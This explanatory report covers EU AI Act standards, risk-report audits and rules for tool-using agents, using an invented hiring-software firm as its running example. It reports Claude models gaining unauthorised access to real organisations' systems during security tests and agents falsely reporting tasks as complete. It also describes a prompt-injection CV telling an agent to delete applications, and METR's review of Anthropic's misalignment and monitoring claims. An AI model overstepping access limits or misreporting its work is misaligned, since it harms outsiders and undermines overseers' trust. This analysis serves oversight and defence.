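California also penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework. This makes the developer's published promises enforceable, but it also gives its lawyers a reason to keep them vague. Vague promises will also be a problem for Illinois's auditors, who can check a named test and threshold but not a promise of "appropriate" testing.

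### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, is a detailed example of this kind of document. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* outlines the report's three subjects: misalignment in high-stakes settings, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend.

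The misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report resembles an assurance case, with eight main claims that together support its conclusion. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that unnoticed severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic rated the overall risk as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

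In October, METR, a research group that evaluates advanced models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after its comments.

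Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. But they based that view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

A conclusion that depends on a model's limited capabilities holds only until the developer builds a more capable one. Anthropic would then need better evidence about its safeguards and training, even if neither had become worse.

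Jurkovic and colleagues also found that the public version left out examples that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker, so someone who read only that version would have trusted the monitoring too much. This is a serious problem for laws that rely on publication, because developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some details and can also withhold embarrassing ones.

METR also reviewed another part of Anthropic's reports, on the automation of research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had much more non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. This time it agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but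 thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A threshold is useful only if people can tell when a model crosses it. According to the blog post on the August report, the best task-based tests for this risk had saturated, meaning models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer distinguish them.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing. Companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that can be clearly confirmed or refuted, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. These gaps are a good reason not to treat an audit as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to delay auditing, since even METR's light review found that the public evidence on monitoring was too favourable.

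### The duties of an agent that calls tools

An AI agent plans several steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as email, databases and web browsers. Suppose the hiring firm turns its software into an agent that collects applications from an inbox, ranks them, books interviews and sends rejections.

The AI Act does not define agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* treats an agent as an AI system built on a model, so the supplier has the duties for the model, the hiring firm has the duties for the system, and the client has the duties of a deployer. The duties for the system depend on what the agent does. The same technology is high-risk when it ranks applicants, but may have to meet only the transparency rules of Article 50 when it summarises meetings.

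The authors recommend listing every action an agent can take, because each can bring in another law:

| What the agent does | What it can trigger |
|---|---|
| Ranks applicants | The AI Act's high-risk duties and EU data protection law |
| Reads and answers email | The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, and rules on confidential communications |
| Publishes job adverts on a platform | The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms |
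| Runs as software that clients install and connect to a network | The Cyber Resilience Act, which has required reports of actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours since September 2026 |

Giving an agent tools also changes what counts as adequate security. A CV might contain a hidden instruction to delete all other applications. Telling the agent in its prompt never to delete anything is not a reliable defence, because the model may follow the applicant's text instead. The paper therefore argues that the restriction must lie outside the model. If the agent has read-only access to the inbox, it cannot delete an application whatever the model outputs.

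Human oversight has to come before any irreversible action if a mistake would be serious enough. For example, the firm could require a recruiter's approval before the agent sends a rejection. The paper suggests holding back only the actions that depend on the recruiter's decision, so the agent could continue to book interviews for other applicants. If the agent had to stop all its work for each approval, a busy client might switch the approvals off.

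### Gaps in the rules for agents

The hardest legal question is when an agent has changed so much that it needs a new conformity assessment. The paper distinguishes three cases. Choosing from a documented list of tools is normal operation if the provider tested and assessed it. If the agent learns after release in ways the first assessment did not cover, that may be a substantial modification, as in any other system. In the third case, the model stays the same but the agent's behaviour drifts, for instance because notes it saved from earlier searches influence how it ranks new applicants.

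The paper concludes that a high-risk agent cannot meet the AI Act's essential requirements if its provider cannot trace such drift. It presents this as the current legal position, but the requirements will not apply to hiring agents until December 2027. The firm can already follow the technical advice by saving dated copies of the agent's tools, memory and permissions, and comparing the agent's behaviour with that of the version the firm assessed.

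Testers cannot try every course of action an agent could take. An agent that chooses among k tools at each of n steps can follow up to kⁿ sequences. With 10 tools and 6 steps, that is a million sequences, and testing 10,000 different ones would cover 1% of them.

The Act has a gap for agents that find new tools while they run. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but the provider can't make one in advance with a service the agent hasn't found yet. The operator of that service is usually neither a model provider nor a system provider, so it has almost no duties under the Act. A firm that uses an agent for hiring should limit it to an approved list of tools.

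The paper finds two more gaps in the European drafts, one on agents that delegate work to other agents and one on memory that builds up across sessions. It also cites a study in which agents reported tasks as complete when they were not. The firm should therefore log sent rejections using the email server's records rather than the agent's own account. By April 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

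### Work at NIST and ISO on evaluating agents

NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It had already asked for comments on agent security, including hidden instructions in the content agents read, agents that meet a goal as written but not as intended, and ways to manage an agent's identity and access rights.

ISO and IEC are amending their AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, and the amendment should define agents. ISO/IEC 27090, a guide to AI cybersecurity that reached its final draft in March 2026, covers hidden instructions and agents that gain extra permissions through their tools. The draft guide to human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, assumes that one system presents its results to one reviewer, so it does not describe a group of agents that pass work to each other.

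Researchers have proposed more specific measurements. Raza and colleagues would evaluate the whole sequence of an agent's actions as well as the final output. The hiring agent might produce an excellent shortlist after opening medical files it had no permission to read, and a test of the shortlist alone would miss this. Their framework also has vetoes. An agent gets the lowest safety rating if at least 20% of its actions are unsafe, however well it does otherwise. If it asks for confirmation in fewer than 80% of the cases where it should, its oversight rating cannot be higher than the second-lowest.

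A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute shows how such a limit would work. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

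Counted by run, the rate is 9 in 43, or 20.9%, just enough for the veto. With 8 runs it would have been 18.6%, which would have avoided the veto but would hardly be reassuring. The 95% Wilson interval for the observed rate is about 11% to 35%, so the verdict depends heavily on chance. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that their framework still needs testing in practice.

### The EU inquiries and the research exemption

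Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

Complete logs are of little use if nobody knows which ones to read. Anthropic found three of these cases by scanning about 141,000 test records, but had missed a set of records that contained the fourth. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

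OpenAI has also disclosed that its agents left test environments and entered outside systems. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

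Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to these tests because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market. This argument is strongest for the fourth case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It is much weaker for tests of models already on the market.

Two arguments support the opposite conclusion. First, Article 2 does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and a test that breaks into a real company's computers seems to fit that description. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and these tests were meant to stay in a simulation. Second, Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The Code also covers development before release. A court would have to decide whether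 the Article 55 duty covers tests of a model that was not yet on the market.

The exemption is useful because researchers need to study dangerous behaviour without completing a conformity assessment first. But they do not need to expose outsiders to the danger, so a sensible limit would be to exempt a test only while the developer keeps it away from systems whose owners have not agreed to take part.

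## Why many AI standards are still immature

AI agents are too new for anyone to expect finished standards for them, but newness doesn't explain the other gaps. Researchers have studied biased data and fragile neural networks for more than a decade, and the Commission still has not cited a standard on either.

A standard can be immature in three ways. First, the document may be unfinished. The logging drafts, for example, mainly need comments, votes and corrections, because engineers already know how to record events with timestamps. Second, a document can be complete but give no usable method. The risk management draft requires the hiring firm to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the firm could follow every clause without learning how to arrive at a figure such as 3%. Third, there may be no agreed scientific method for a committee to write down. For example, nobody has a test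 that shows whether software will withstand future attacks.

More drafting time is enough only when a standard is immature because the document is unfinished. If the standard lacks a method, the drafters must also make a decision they have so far left to providers, and if the science is missing, more research is needed. The sixteen months that lawmakers added for hiring software will therefore help much more with standards for logging than with those for robustness.

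The table places each activity by the obstacle that will probably take longest to remove. Several activities face more than one.

| Activity | Main obstacle | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | None of the three | EN 18286 is finished and cited, though nobody yet knows how well it works |
| Risk management | No usable method | The draft has a full procedure but no way to derive an acceptable level of risk |
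| Data quality | Unfinished document | International measures exist; the European draft is not finished |
| Bias | No usable method | Testers can calculate every common measure, but the published documents don't say which one governs |
| Accuracy | Unfinished document | The statistics are old and reliable; the separate draft began only in August 2026 |
| Robustness | No agreed science | Most uses have no accepted list of disturbances, and proofs rarely work for large networks |
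| Cybersecurity | No agreed science | A failed attack says little about a more skilled attacker |
| Logging | Unfinished document | The techniques are familiar |
| Human oversight | No agreed science | Experiments show that reviewers miss errors, but there is no accepted test of good oversight |
| Conformity assessment | Unfinished document | General rules for certifiers exist, but the AI drafts are incomplete and depend on all the others |

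The entry for bias is the most debatable. The conflict between equal error rates and equal selection rates is mathematical, so experiments cannot remove it, though one could still call bias a scientific problem because researchers disagree about fairness.

### When the same CV gets two scores

A standard test should give about the same result in two laboratories that follow the same instructions. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that AI undermines this expectation in several ways. The most basic is that many models can give different outputs for the same input.

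Suppose the hiring software scores the nurse's CV at 0.47 on Monday and 0.51 on Tuesday, although neither the CV nor the software has changed. The pass mark is 0.50, so the nurse passes only on Tuesday. In a laboratory, the firm can prevent this by fixing the hardware, the software versions and the seed, which is the number a computer uses to generate its random choices. But those conditions often differ from ordinary use, where many machines share the work and suppliers update their models.

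Bisconti and Galisai would therefore define reproducibility as the stability of measured properties, not as identical outputs. A laboratory would first measure the software with fixed seeds and versions. It would then change the conditions in controlled ways, for example by adding noise to the input or using other hardware, and report how much the results vary. The provider would declare which parts of the system behave randomly and supply a test environment that outsiders can run.

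Random behaviour in AI systems is a smaller obstacle than it first appears, because engineers already work with materials that vary. Samples of concrete differ in strength, so designers rely on a strength that about 95% of the material should exceed.

However, a stable average can hide unstable decisions. Suppose 100 of the client's 2,000 qualified applicants score so close to the pass mark that each run passes or fails them at random, with even odds. Another 1,830 always pass, and the remaining 70 always fail. In about 95% of runs, between 93.5% and 94.5% of qualified applicants will pass, and a laboratory would call that stable. Yet roughly 50 people will get a different result from one run to the next. A standard should also require reporting the share of individual decisions that change between runs, which here is about 2.5% of qualified applicants.

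Someone also has to decide how much variation is too much. Bisconti and Galisai refer to "declared variance bounds", which suggests the provider would declare them. If the firm declared a range of 88% to 98%, its pass rate for qualified applicants could fall from 94% to 89% without leaving the range. Another 100 qualified people a year would then fail to pass.

### Data, benchmarks and updates

Many providers control only part of their data because they use records that other organisations collected, or open data with incomplete documentation. Bisconti and Galisai argue that requiring full control would block legitimate products and leaving data out of a standard would protect nobody, so the amount of control and evidence required should depend on the risk.

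A carmaker can test a sample of each steel delivery, but the hiring firm cannot do quite the same with its supplier's language model. Running CVs through the model shows how it treats those CVs, not what was in its training data. Because hiring is high-risk, a firm that scales its effort to the risk should look harder, but it still can't examine records that the supplier never kept.

Benchmarks are a more serious problem. According to Bisconti and Galisai, they often reward a model for matching surface patterns, and a small change in the data can cause a large drop in performance. Bias and manipulation also depend on the setting, so a single score gives little information about them. Bisconti and Galisai want families of tests instead, including attacks by people independent of the developers.

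Suppose two such teams attack the hiring software. One gets 26% of its unqualified applicants through and the other gets 41%. The difference may come from the teams rather than the software, and an authority would not know which figure to use. Bisconti and Galisai acknowledge that it is "inherently difficult" to make such tests precise enough for conformity assessment. They suggest shared, regularly updated libraries of realistic attacks. If both teams used the same library, their results would be easier to compare. But developers could train their systems to resist the attacks in the library, and the score would then be a less reliable measure of resistance to new ones.

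Changes after release look easier to handle. Repeating every test after every update could cost too much, so a standard would have to separate what a provider can monitor continuously, what it should test periodically and which changes call for a formal reassessment. The hiring firm could already adopt a rule of this kind, for instance by running 1,000 stored CVs after each update and repeating the full evaluation if more than 20 decisions change. The standard would need to specify how a firm should justify the threshold of 20 changes.

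Where nobody knows a suitable threshold, Bisconti and Galisai propose that providers release a system in stages and monitor it closely. The firm could start with one client whose recruiters still read every application. This would produce the evidence needed to set a threshold. The first applicants would also be helping to find the software's faults, so the recruiters, not the software, should decide on their applications.

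### One method and many thresholds

AI is usually one component of a larger system. In an example from Bisconti and Galisai, a model predicts when equipment will fail. Any harm comes from how people use the prediction, so the risk depends on how operators interpret it, whether they learn to ignore it after false alarms, and how the maintenance schedule changes. The same model could therefore pose very different risks in two factories.

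Horizontal standards, which cover AI in every field, cannot set one acceptable error rate. Bisconti and Galisai note that a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that a horizontal standard define the methods, records and types of test, and that a sectoral standard add the operating conditions and thresholds. A clinical standard might require a minimum sensitivity and specificity for patient groups in which a disease is common or rare. A rail standard could use the same tests with different limits.

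The hiring software shows why the conditions matter as much as the threshold. It passes 94% of qualified applicants (its sensitivity) and rejects 95% of unqualified ones (its specificity). If 2,000 of 10,000 applicants are qualified, about 82% of the people it passes are qualified (its precision). If only 500 are qualified, the same software with the same error rates passes 470 qualified and 475 unqualified people, so its precision drops to about 50%.

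Dividing the work this way makes sense for medicine and railways, which have specialised regulators and long experience of what goes wrong. Hiring has much less of either. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) found that most sectors had no established AI standards of their own in early 2025, with exceptions including BS 30440 for healthcare and ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles. Even a hiring standard might be too general, because passing an unqualified surgeon is worse than passing an unqualified warehouse worker.

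It is also unclear who should choose sectoral thresholds. A committee of hiring software companies would know the subject well but have an interest in a lenient limit. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns of regulatory power shifting to private actors, and a specialised committee could make this worse if fewer outsiders attend.

Two layers can also leave gaps in oversight. Bisconti and Galisai worry that the authority for a sector and the authority for digital technology may each assume that the other is checking a particular safeguard, so they recommend joint training and cooperation. For some products, it will be hard to tell which rules apply. A healthcare company told Kilian and colleagues that its imaging tools clearly came under the rules for medical devices, but that adding a language component made its obligations less clear.

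A sectoral standard that refers to horizontal test methods cannot be finished until those methods are ready, and the drafts on accuracy and robustness are among the least advanced. The thresholds, which providers most want to know, would therefore come last.

### Can developers turn the rules into tasks?

Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The organisations had between 5 and about 4,000 employees. Many were unsure what evidence would prove that they had complied, especially for bias testing and robustness. They contrasted this with ISO 27001, the established information security standard, which has clear verification procedures. One manufacturer could document how it had developed its system but did not know which methods of validating the system's performance an assessor would accept.

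The manufacturer's uncertainty began where the work moved from governance to testing, which matches the table. But most of the European drafts were not public at the time, so the interviews cannot show how much of the confusion a finished standard would have removed. Kilian also runs a company that tests AI and sits on the board of an industry association, both of which have an interest in how the standards turn out.

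The interviewees expected to need about 12 months to comply with a single standard. *Making digital regulation work*, an account of the study on the OECD's AI site, gives 6 to 12 months. Providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10% to 20% of their managers' time. Companies that already followed medical device rules were more confident, which suggests that part of the difficulty comes from firms' inexperience rather than from the AI standards.

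Kilian and colleagues prefer standards that set a goal and let firms choose how to reach it, because prescribed methods can hold back innovation. Such a standard would not have helped the manufacturer much, since the firm was already free to choose a method but lacked one that others would accept as proof. Standards that set goals also need an agreed way to measure whether firms have reached them.

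Earlier research suggests that the problem is not specific to AI. Kosenkov, Elahidoost and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Mapping Study on Requirements Engineering for Regulatory Compliance of Software Systems*, reviewed 280 studies published from 2017 to 2023, mostly on fields such as privacy and quality. Of these, 255 mentioned at least one difficulty with compliance:

| Difficulty | Studies that mention it | Share of the 255 |
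|---|---|---|
| Abstract rules | 96 | 38% |
| Conflict with existing ways of working | 84 | 33% |
| Need for specialist knowledge | 72 | 28% |
| Missing or inadequate methods | 71 | 28% |
| Proving compliance | 55 | 22% |

Kosenkov and colleagues counted standards as a kind of regulation, and some of the complaints about abstract wording were about standards. Developers may therefore still not understand what to do after a standard is written. Many of the studies accepted that rules are deliberately abstract, because a law has to cover situations its drafters cannot foresee, but many others asked for something more concrete.

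The numbers measure how often researchers mention a difficulty, not how often developers fail. Most of the studies mentioned a difficulty only to explain why the research was worth doing. It may be more telling that only about 14% of the 280 studies considered involving both software engineers and legal experts in developing their methods. Without this collaboration, engineers may build a system that works but doesn't meet the legal requirements, or lawyers may ask for something nobody can test.

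*From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) describes translating rules into software requirements as still largely manual and error-prone. According to the paper, developers have no systematic way to do even the first step, which is identifying the clauses of a law that imply a software requirement.

### A test of automatic translation

Language models might do some of this work. TERE4AI, an open-source tool, stores the AI Act as individual duties, permissions and exemptions, which one language model extracted and another checked. The tool uses a system's documentation to propose facts about it, which a person can correct. Fixed rules then determine the risk level, and a language model writes requirements specific to that system, each citing the provisions it is based on.

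In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) tested their tool on two open-source systems in November. One ranks CVs, much like the invented firm's software, and the other outlines organs and tissues in medical scans. The tool wrote 250 requirements. Five experts in AI ethics rated a random sample of 37, all based on Articles 9 to 15. A majority of the experts gave high marks to all 37 for correctness and completeness, to 36 for being specific to the system, and to 35 for clarity.

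These results show that the tool can restate the Act's wording for a particular product, but not that a developer who completed the list would comply with the law. The experts were not lawyers, and they compared each requirement only with the provisions it cited, so they would not have noticed a missing duty. Nobody opened the code, although five of the 18 requirements sampled for the CV tool named program files. The study also had no baseline, so a general chatbot might have done as well.

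The experts gave almost every requirement 4 or 5 points out of 5. Their agreement coefficient for correctness and completeness was slightly below zero, no better than chance. They agreed that the output was good but not on which requirements were better. A language model that judged the same sample matched the expert majority on correctness and completeness every time, but a judge that gave every requirement a high mark would have done the same. The test therefore provides no evidence that the model could catch a bad requirement.

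The experts disagreed even about the medical tool's risk level. Three considered the tool high-risk, one thought the Act prohibited it and one could not tell. The documentation did not establish 39 of the 44 facts sought.

Some experts also noted that subjective wording made it unclear how much a developer has to do and how anyone would verify it. Suppose the hiring firm uses the tool and gets an instruction to examine its past applications for bias, with a citation to Article 10 and the name of the right file. The firm would know where to start, but not which measure of bias to use or what result to aim for, because the tool can only provide a method that the law or a standard contains.

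### A common vocabulary for systems and norms

TERE4AI starts from the law, whereas *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms* (Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum, 2025) proposes starting from the system. Developers would use a shared language to describe what each component does and link it to the principles it affects. They would choose from a list of functions fixed in advance, such as extracting data, predicting labels and ranking items, so that two developers would describe similar systems in the same way.

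Each link would represent a kind of effect. In one example, a recommender system supports technical robustness because it behaves consistently, but may increase bias because it relies too much on popular items. The language would also have a link for potential effects, and it would record each component's inputs, outputs and dependence on other components.

For the hiring software, a description could look like this:

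| Component | Function | Depends on | Possible links |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV reader | Extracts data | The supplier's language model | May harm fairness if it misses skills in some groups' CVs |
| Ranking model | Ranks items | The CV reader | Supports consistency; may harm fairness by copying past decisions |
| Review screen | Presents results | The ranking model | Supports human oversight; may harm it if recruiters see only the top names |

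The column on dependence is the most useful part because, unlike a list of general principles, it shows the firm which other components a change may affect. If the supplier updates its language model, for example, the firm knows to test the ranking and the screen as well as the model.

The links don't include the size of an effect or how to measure it, so two products with the same description could differ greatly in how fairly they treat people. Di Scala and colleagues want the language to inform an assessment, not to serve as a stamp of approval. They expect to begin with a few types of system because the technology keeps changing, and they have not yet built or tested the language.

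The German standards bodies DIN and DKE have a related project, SMART Standards, which aims to make standards readable and partly executable by machines. Kilian and colleagues note that most standards are PDFs that people have to read and interpret. With machine-readable standards, software could check whether a test report contains a confidence interval. But vague terms such as "appropriate" would be no easier for a machine to apply than for an engineer.

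### Whether to standardise now or wait

In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes a tension among the experts between meeting the law's original deadline and getting the standards technically right. If they publish too early, they may lock in a bad method for years.

In 2004, NIST guidance encouraged complicated passwords and regular changes, and organisations around the world adopted such rules. People responded with predictable variations of their old passwords, and in 2017 NIST advised against both practices. A harmonised standard on AI could be harder to abandon than those password rules because of the presumption of conformity. A provider that passed an outdated test could still use it to show compliance, and would have little reason to pay for a better one.

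On the other side, Bisconti and Galisai argue that without shared methods, every provider has to devise its own proof and every assessor has to judge unfamiliar evidence. Even an imperfect common test lets clients compare products and lets providers notice when a new version is worse than the last. They go too far when they call standards "the only credible way" to turn legal duties into engineering practice, since developers of general-purpose models already work under a code of practice instead. But their main point is strong, because firms can still sell AI while standards are delayed, each using its own method, and some of those methods will be worse than a committee's.

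*Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, called for 24 more months before the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, and for standards to use existing industry practice wherever possible. Existing practice is a sensible basis for logging standards because it is already good. But practice on bias and human oversight is often weak, and a committee that copied it could write those weaknesses into the standard.

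There is little reason to wait when only the document is unfinished, as with logging, because a flaw in a log format is easy to correct later. If drafters have left a choice to providers, they could at least standardise what providers must report, including both measures of bias and the number of test runs. Those figures would stay useful even if experts changed their minds about which measure matters most.

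A standard for robustness and attacks could require a provider to test its system, describe the tests, and test again when better tests appear, without treating any current test as sufficient. The hiring firm would then know which tests to run and what to record, but it would have less certainty than it wants, because an authority could still decide that the results were not good enough.
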